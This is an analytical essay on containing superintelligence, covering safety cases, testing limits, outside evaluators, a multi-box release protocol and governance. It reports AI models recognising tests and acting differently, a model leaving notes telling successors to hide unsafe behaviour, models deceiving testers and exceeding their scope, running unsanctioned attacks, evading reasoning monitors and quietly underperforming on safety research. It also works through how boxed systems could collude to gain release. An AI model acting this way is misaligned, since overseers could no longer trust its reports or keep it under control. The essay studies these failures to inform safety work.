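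OpenAI publicly adopted the idea of safety cases in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

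The guidelines ask developers to:

- avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and check the training tasks with both AI agents and people;
- keep testing the isolation, and every service the model could reach, with partly trained versions of the model;
- watch the run live, and store its records where nobody can alter them;
- track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which training must stop.

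The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since gone somewhat further, because Control Room now requires an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent.

Several senior managers would review each run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. But all of the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to go ahead, so they share an incentive to approve it, which could weaken an otherwise strong veto rule.

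An outsider can find faults that insiders miss or excuse. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that its conclusion wasn't adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially at an earlier stage. The conclusion may still have been correct, but a safety case is supposed to give people a good reason to believe its conclusion.

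### How much testing can show

Testing alone can't support the very low failure rates that a superintelligence would need. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p*:

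| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

At one trial a second, three billion trials would take 95 years. If a single failure occurred, the tester would need about 4.7 billion trials in all to support the same claim.

Real records fall far short of this. Anthropic found six break-ins among 141,006 test runs in 2026. If it repeated those runs with better safeguards and had no break-ins, it could claim only that the rate was below about 1 in 47,000. A laboratory that sent a superintelligence 180 requests a year for 30 years without trouble could claim a rate below 1 in 1,800 requests. A one-in-a-million annual limit would require a rate below 1 in 180 million requests.

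Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers at NASA, made this argument about flight software in 1993 and concluded that nobody could test it long enough to measure such low failure rates. Aviation regulators use the one-in-a-billion limit more as a target for analysis than as a result to be shown by tests. Engineers calculate the risk of rare hardware failures from the known failure rates of parts, and regulators require strict methods for writing and checking software without giving it a failure probability.

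Operators of a superintelligence could do something similar. Two independent barriers that each fail once in about 32,000 trials would fail together about once in a billion. Testing each barrier to the 1-in-32,000 level would take about 95,000 trials, or 190,000 for both. That is feasible, but this many trials is enough only if the third condition holds.

A safety analysis is also unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. In its analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new flight-control system. In two crashes they did not regain control, and 346 people died. A safety case that relies on staff to recognise a dangerous answer from a superintelligence rests on a similar but bolder assumption.

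Tests can also leave out the situation that matters. After a model that works alone for long periods behaved unexpectedly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, and that test conditions never perfectly match real use. OpenAI responds by widening access in stages, which is reasonable for a model whose early failures are small but much less so for a superintelligence.

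### Systems that recognise a test

The statistics above are valid only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a system misbehaves on one in 1,000 real requests, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see one failure in 100,000 trials and underestimate the failure rate a hundredfold. If the system recognised every test, testers would learn nothing about its behaviour in use, even from three billion clean trials.

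Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one record of each kind, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. The models in the study are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so current models would probably score higher.

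Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and sometimes it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, found with OpenAI that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The article also reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

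OpenAI's plan to track test recognition and stop training if it exceeds a set level is a good precaution, but it depends on accurate tracking. Developers can easily count the times a model writes "this looks like a test," but they can easily miss the times it recognizes a test without mentioning it. They might make their tests more realistic, though a superintelligence would presumably be better at detecting tests than they would be at disguising them.

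Some evidence about containment doesn't depend on the system's behaviour. An engineer can measure how much data a link carries, check that a switch cuts the power, or prove that a program accepts only five kinds of request, all before the superintelligence is running. Evaluation awareness therefore undermines tests of the system much more than tests of the container. It still weakens OpenAI's exercises in which models try to break out, because a model that recognised the exercise could fail on purpose. Even if the model tried its hardest, its failure would show only that the boundary holds against today's models.

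### Who should judge

Deciding whether the evidence is good enough involves setting a limit on risk and checking whether the system stays below it. Setting the limit is a judgement about how much risk people should bear, and developers have no special authority to make it. Checking is a technical job that requires access to the developer's machines, records and staff.

Outside researchers had some access early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. But in METR's later study of Anthropic's pace of research, the company redacted most of the key evidence. METR said much of what it saw there had several plausible interpretations, so readers who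 can't see the evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it with "employee-like access". Anthropic has kept much of its pledge. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

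In November, OpenAI signed agreements that let Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire see selected models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against the company, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

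This work is useful but falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called the original promise "an awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

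The publication terms are more mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The projects mainly test how models behave and whether monitors would catch them, not whether the boundary holds, so checking that first condition falls largely to OpenAI's own engineers.

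The more serious weakness is that both companies choose their own evaluators and decide what they may see. The NRC, in contrast, keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States and can order a plant to shut down. An embedded evaluator can at most publish a critical report, which may embarrass a developer into acting but wouldn't stop one that was determined to run a superintelligence.

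Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least make their safety cases comparable. But the companies would still be judging an industry they lead. Evaluators of a superintelligence would need the access METR has at Anthropic and the power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over a reactor, and they would need to be free to refuse permission when a safety case left them unsure.

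## Is containment enough if the system's goals cannot be trusted?

Writers on containment disagree about how much it matters that nobody can verify a superintelligence's goals. Some think containment can replace alignment if the system's answers are narrow enough. Others think it can only be a backup for alignment, or a temporary measure that gives people time to solve alignment before the system escapes.

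### Replacing alignment with narrow answers

The argument for relying on containment alone is that a system's goals matter only through what it can do. If a sealed system can only submit proofs for a program to accept or reject, it can do little more with terrible goals than with excellent ones, so the operators don't need to know its goals.

A system's goals matter once people use answers they can't fully check, such as policy advice or a new drug with harms that trials might miss. Containment alone is therefore enough only for a fairly small part of what people want from a superintelligence.

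Containment alone also leaves a dangerous system in existence. If a thief copies the weights, or a later owner lets the system communicate more freely with the outside world, nothing in the system itself makes it safe. Good goals, by contrast, would normally be present in every copy.

### Options and motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the danger into two claims: that superintelligent agents might have the option of permanently taking power from humanity, and that they might be motivated to take it. Containment addresses the first by limiting an AI's options, while alignment addresses the second by shaping how the AI evaluates the options it has. Carlsmith asks people who doubt the first claim to judge the second separately. Someone who thinks AI will never be that powerful can still agree that it would be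 frightening to depend on its good will if it were.

Bostrom considered capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure at best. He argued that people will have to learn to choose a superintelligence's motives unless they plan to keep it contained forever.

Arithmetic supports using both containment and alignment. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a system would try to break out, and a one in 100 chance each year that its containment would fail if it tried. The chance of a breakout in the first year is then one in 1,000, although neither safeguard is very good by itself.

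That calculation needs separate evidence for each number, but developers often get both from the same source. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This helps the company judge whether training has given the model good values and helps monitors catch bad behaviour. A model that learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning would weaken both safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write such thoughts down, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI nevertheless calls alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

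Alignment might need to achieve less than its name suggests. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, whatever else it wants. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent with five values in strict order of priority:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid large or irreversible effects;
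5. do the task.

These values are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. For example, if an agent loses 100 points for acting without approval and the task is never worth more than 10, disobeying always lowers its score. Nayebi proves that an agent with these values always waits for approval in a simple one-round game. If training gets the values slightly wrong, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents.

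These proofs suggest that corrigibility is achievable in principle, and that it requires far fewer values than all of human morality. But they assume an agent that already has roughly the right values, and today's developers cannot inspect the values they train into their models. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent an attacker has modified, whether it will stay corrigible. And a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good if its supervisors make poor decisions.

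### The multi-box proposal

The most ambitious plan for using containment as a stage comes from Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*. He proposes that several superintelligences work out alignment by checking one another, without any human judging the results:

1. Operators put several very different superintelligences in separate boxes. The systems can't communicate with people or directly with each other. They can only submit documents of a few fixed types to a shared record.
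2. A system that wants to change its own software or hardware submits a request. The others vote on whether the change would make it more able or willing to escape.
3. A system that thinks it has become aligned submits a proof in ordinary language. Outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software.
4. The other systems judge the proof without seeing each other's verdicts.
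5. Systems gain reputation for correct judgements and lose it for wrong ones. If one hides a secret message in a document and the others confirm it, the protocol terminates that system.
6. A system leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

The protocol decides which judgements are correct by finding the largest group of systems that usually agree with each other and taking that group's majority verdict. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre was flat. Honest students give the same answer, while liars who haven't agreed on a story probably don't.

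Negozio supports the idea with a theorem. Suppose two honest systems make independent mistakes at rates *a* and *b*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *ab*. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of judgements. He assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as if by coin toss. The protocol can then set a threshold between the two rates, such as 66%. With ten systems and 200 judgements, his formula gives at least a 98.9% chance that the honest systems, if there are two or more, form the largest group above the threshold, with no ties.

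The protocol depends heavily on the coin-toss assumption, which is doubtful. A verdict on a proof is either yes or no, so there is only one wrong answer. Systems that always gave it would always agree with each other. If six systems out of ten did so, they would be the largest group, and the protocol would treat their lies as the truth. They wouldn't need to communicate, because systems that all want to get out could each decide to accept every proof that leads to a release.

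A system that rarely lied would be even harder to catch. Suppose it judged 195 of the 200 items as honestly as the other systems and lied about the five that decided who got out. It would agree with an honest system about 80% of the time, well above the threshold. It would earn a high reputation, which it could then use in the votes that mattered most.

Negozio admits several other limits. He doesn't explain how to build superintelligences that differ enough from each other, or how to box them physically, and running many of them would take an enormous amount of computing. He also assumes they can align themselves. If they can't, the protocol runs forever without releasing anything.

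He also concedes that using more boxes raises the chance that at least one system escapes. If each box independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6% for ten boxes and about 63% for 100. The plan also depends on the systems being varied, which makes this worse because different systems may find different flaws. The public would get no benefit until the first release, because the boxed systems can't answer anyone's questions, so the whole benefit depends on releasing the right system.

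### Good behaviour in a box

Any plan that uses containment as a stage has to end with a decision about whether to release the system, and good behaviour in confinement is poor evidence for that decision. A system with good goals would behave well in confinement, but so would a patient system with bad goals if it expected to gain more by waiting. Giving the system a real opportunity to take power would distinguish the two, but nobody can do that safely. Operators could stage a false opportunity, but a superintelligence might recognise it, just as current models already recognise many tests.

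Suppose that before any testing, the operators think there is a 50% chance that a system has good goals, a 40% chance that it has bad goals and is careless, and a 10% chance that it has bad goals and is patient. Years of observation would expose a careless system. If nothing goes wrong, the chance of good goals rises to 83%, but the chance that it has bad goals and is patient also rises, from 10% to 17%, and further years of good behaviour won't lower it.

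People present a similar problem. Nobody can be sure how a politician would behave with absolute power, and the record of those who got it isn't reassuring. Constitutions deal with this mostly by dividing power, so that less depends on one person's character. In Carlsmith's terms, this limits politicians' options, which is necessary because their motives can't be verified.

Roman Yampolskiy concludes that a confined superintelligence should never be let out. If good behaviour in the box is the only evidence, he is right. A 17% chance of releasing a hostile superintelligence would be far too high, and waiting longer wouldn't reduce it. The operators would need other evidence, such as a reliable reading of the system's goals from its inner workings, and no method for obtaining that exists yet.

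### The cost of never letting it out

A permanent ban on release would sacrifice little if people wanted a superintelligence only for proofs or a few hundred laboratory requests a year. Most economic uses need much wider access. A system can't manage a company's accounts, maintain its software or run its deliveries without reading private records and acting on them many times a day. Customers pay for this freedom to act, which containment removes. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the shelved model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help.

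Developers' long-term aims also conflict with permanent containment. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), lists "a personal AGI" for everyone, meaning an artificial general intelligence that works for one person, as one of the company's three main goals. He also thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence against other AI, including real-time protection against rogue agents. A sealed machine that answers once a day couldn't provide real-time protection.

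Operators could recover some of the lost value by releasing only the system's products, such as the power-grid program discussed earlier. Weaker AI with better-understood behaviour could do the work that needs wide access. This is a reasonable compromise, but it would still give up much of the advantage of having a superintelligence.

### How well developers can align models now

Any decision to release a superintelligence will depend on its alignment, and developers' own documents show some progress in aligning current models. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond their permitted targets. Without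 the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

AISI tested the same two models in a different simulation and found the opposite trend. Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, it continued after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. AISI noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it realised the test was a simulation. The publication Transformer raises the reverse worry about OpenAI's results, that Astra may behave well in alignment tests because it knows it is being tested.

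Both results can be accurate, because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. Pachocki calls the generalisation of good behaviour to new situations the fundamental challenge of alignment. Developers commonly reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. They also train models on text that encourages good values, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach a model to bend those values to fit the goal. A superintelligence with real power would be in a situation unlike anything in its training, so a score of 0% on one test is very weak evidence of what it would do.

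Alignment can get worse from one model to the next, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld for deception and for exceeding its authorised scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, as OpenAI wanted, but would also continue without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is still hard to train a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits.

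Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same underlying model and reward the correct behaviour in further training. The company later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety document, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. So OpenAI's tests were good enough to stop one release, but they are getting harder to trust, and a superintelligence with the same faults might not show them in a test.

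Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This rating may rest on the model's limited abilities or its safeguards, so it is not the same as a finding that the model is aligned. If a much more capable system were released, only good goals would still be a reason for confidence, but the word "low" doesn't show how much the rating depends on the model's goals.

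Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects that researchers will probably need help from more powerful AI to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. If so, people may need a very capable system to learn how to trust such systems, which is a strong reason to treat containment as a temporary stage.

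### Letting AI work on alignment

There is some evidence that AI can do useful alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time.

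The researchers designed the score to reward broad improvement. They measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed on several benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 50% on all three would score 50%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's other abilities.

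The leading method for each fault also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

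A smaller experiment tested something closer to aligning a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score in an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so the result is weak evidence that a model could align a far more capable one.

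The larger limitation is that every fault in the study already had a test, which gave the agents a score to improve. The faults that matter most in a superintelligence may not have one, because they may be rare or first appear when it has real power. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents weren't entirely trustworthy either. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans.

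Much alignment research can't be scored objectively. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, argues that automated research could go wrong even if no AI sabotaged it. The researchers would know if they had failed to find a solution, but they might produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI noticed. Developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't aligned, and could release a superintelligence from containment because of those errors.

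AI may also do safety research badly without making it obvious. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. The company's monitors hadn't flagged the problem as misalignment in the internal sessions where researchers first noticed it. Operators who asked a contained superintelligence to solve alignment would need to detect much subtler failures than this, in work that they might not be able to do themselves.

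## Who would direct a contained superintelligence, and for whose benefit?

If containment worked perfectly and the system did exactly what its operators asked, the operators would decide which problems it worked on, who saw the answers and what anyone paid for them. They could also use it against other people, because containment only keeps the system from acting on its own.

### Power for whoever holds the controls

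Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he warned that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He pictured one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best systems. The values of about ten AIs would then determine almost everything. He added that nobody can choose those values yet, because alignment is unsolved. If someone solved it, the people who chose the values would have the power instead.

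Even dictators have needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that AI and robots could end this dependence. The wealthy would then have little reason to support public education or a basic income, because neither production nor military strength would depend on population size. A few AI companies could also punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He presents this as an extreme scenario that may be unlikely. Power is far less concentrated today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP.

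Strict containment makes Carvalho's scenario less likely. A machine that only returns proofs or fills in laboratory forms can't replace an army or a civil service, so its operators would still need soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. The danger grows as the machine is allowed more kinds of output.

Even a narrow interface could give its operators a large advantage. The twenty yes-or-no answers that pick the best medicine from a million compounds could also pick the best poison. Mathematical results could be dangerous too, since an operator who alone knew a fast way to break common encryption could read other people's messages. Governments already watch for such discoveries. In December 2026 the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task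 force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Some critics think the people in charge are the only real danger. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and fears "technofascists" instead. Her fear may be justified even if she is wrong about superintelligence, because governments can already use weaker AI for mass surveillance and automated warfare.

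### Domination without a takeover

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what people would lose. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

- **Domination:** somebody has illegitimate power to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent doesn't dominate the players.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives, for example to get food and shelter or form friendships.
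- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power and sets aside the case in which people use AI to seize it, but his terms fit that case well. A dictator who ruled the world with a contained superintelligence would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. Containment could therefore succeed completely at keeping humanity in charge while one person dominated everyone else.

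Bales notes that on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, the ability to control others is enough to dominate them, even if no one uses it. A board that could withhold a cure from a country would therefore dominate that country even if it always sent the medicine. This is why a generous owner isn't enough to make a system a public-interest tool. The people who depend on the owner need some way to object, and to remove the owner if objecting fails.

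Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extremely great power, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative. Human operators would need less powerful AI to disempower others, because they would already have money, lawyers, staff and perhaps an army. A moderate advantage over their rivals might be enough.

Choosing better people would only partly solve the problem. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo writes that he used to think the best protection was for good people to build advanced AI first, but he now expects that even they would be tempted. Leaders who had taken reckless decisions along the way might fear a trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AI how to avoid one. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* adds that even the wisest leader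 is a single point of failure, whom others can corrupt, coerce or replace, and more people will try as the prize grows.

### Four arrangements

Most proposals for directing such a system resemble one of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accountability | Security | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private developer | To its owners and, through regulators, to the host government | Good if regulators insist, but competition discourages spending on it | To shareholders and to customers who can pay |
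| National project | To one government, and to its voters as far as secrecy allows | Probably the best against outsiders | To its own citizens first, if the government chooses |
| Shared international laboratory | To the member states | Harder, with staff from many countries, but members have less reason to steal | To members, on agreed terms |
| Inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency | Makes other projects answer to an outside body | Sets a minimum for every project it can enter | None by itself |

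Control by a private developer is closest to present practice. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a government's rules, with stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation and shareholders worldwide. Bostrom concedes that this is very imperfect but thinks it would be more practical and inclusive than the alternatives, especially if AGI comes soon.

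Worldwide shareholding would give people in many countries a stake in success. But it would share profits in proportion to what people can invest, so people with no savings would get nothing. Small shareholders also rarely direct a company. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* describes the model as a temporary compromise, not a plan for governing superintelligence itself, and says that versions with several companies wouldn't differ greatly from the status quo.

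A regulated company has one advantage over a government project. If the company and its host government must both approve a use of the system, either can block it. This check works only while their interests differ. Kokotajlo expects a company with a secret AGI to confide in the president early, so that the president would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. The government would then be protecting the company from scrutiny.

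A national project could use soldiers and intelligence services to guard the weights. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Kokotajlo points out that its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Congress should have been supervising the project. A national project also exposes people in other countries to the risk of a failure without giving them a vote, so it is unlikely to pass the test of reasonable acceptance.

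In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that major governments could set up a project for existing developers to join. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that such a project should learn from Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global satellite system. AGI would mainly have commercial uses, as satellites did, whereas the Manhattan Project was military and the physics laboratory CERN is scientific.

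Intelsat shows that countries can jointly own a technology of great strategic value, but not that they would direct it as equals. Votes depended on investment, and the United States held about 61% when the organisation began in 1964. A joint AI laboratory would also have a security problem that Intelsat didn't. A member country could leave with a copy of the weights and no longer need the others, whereas a country that left Intelsat couldn't take a satellite with it.

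OpenAI's leaders also proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would regulate only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, set security levels and restrict deployment. It would find projects partly by tracking chips and electricity use.

The IAEA itself has inspectors but no police force. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors of AI would have a harder job in one respect. They couldn't detect a theft by taking inventory, as nuclear inspectors can with uranium, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. An inspectorate also doesn't choose what a system works on or who gets the results, so it would have to supplement one of the other arrangements.

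A shared laboratory under a separate inspectorate seems most likely to pass all three tests for a public-interest tool, but governments might need many years to create it. A regulated company under an inspectorate could exist much sooner, though it would also need a rule for sharing the benefits, such as a licence requiring it to supply medicines at cost. OpenAI's leaders wanted people around the world to set the limits for such systems democratically, but admitted that they didn't know how to design a process for doing so. Nobody has yet shown one that works on that scale.

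### Dividing the controls

Under any of these arrangements, the designers could divide the controls so that no one person or government held them all. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a digital key into, say, five shares, so that any three can be combined to rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it.

The idea comes from school geometry. Three points determine exactly one parabola of the form y = a + bx + cx², but infinitely many such parabolas pass through any two. The designers let *a* be the secret key, choose *b* and *c* at random and give each of the five keyholders one point on the curve. Three keyholders can pool their points and calculate *a*, but two can't narrow it down. (The real method uses a form of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, which makes this last claim exact.)

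Suppose that widening a superintelligence's interface required approval from three of five governments. If each had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to a misuse, the chance that at least three would agree is about 0.9%. Any one government should be able to order a shutdown. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing to act in an emergency, all five would fail only one time in 100,000. This rule would also lead to more needless shutdowns. If each government had a 1% chance per year of stopping the system without good reason, it would happen about once in twenty years.

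Governments aren't independent of one another, however, because allies often agree and a powerful state can press weaker ones. The host country could also seize the building and replace the lock. Divided keys would make a seizure slower and more obvious, which might give the other governments time to respond.

### Secrecy and accountability

The public can't hold the operators to account without knowing what they do, including whether they ask the AI for cures or for weapons. But publishing some information, such as the guards' schedules and every bug the operators find, would help anyone trying to steal the model's weights.

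Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public usually hears about a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the latest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

He once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard anyway, and that China would find out by spying even if the American public didn't. He told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that security staff at major AI companies have told him China has probably already penetrated those companies. This is hearsay from people he didn't name. If they are right, though, secrecy keeps more information from the public than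 from the most capable spies.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes a compromise. Companies would keep the weights secret but tell the public what their newest systems can do. They would publish their safety cases and let employees criticise those cases without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model a company uses internally. Kokotajlo thinks these steps could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety cases, though he isn't confident in the particular recommendations.

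The last recommendation suits current models much better than a contained superintelligence. If 10,000 people could question the system, it could try to persuade each of them. Outsiders could instead examine the container, the proofs about its software and the records of its use without talking to the system.

How much operators can safely publish depends on the design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A verified narrow interface comes close to this standard, because knowing that a program accepts only five kinds of request doesn't help anyone submit a sixth. A facility that relies on guards' routines is much less safe once outsiders know them. Another reason to prefer narrow interfaces, then, is that the public can inspect them with little loss of security.

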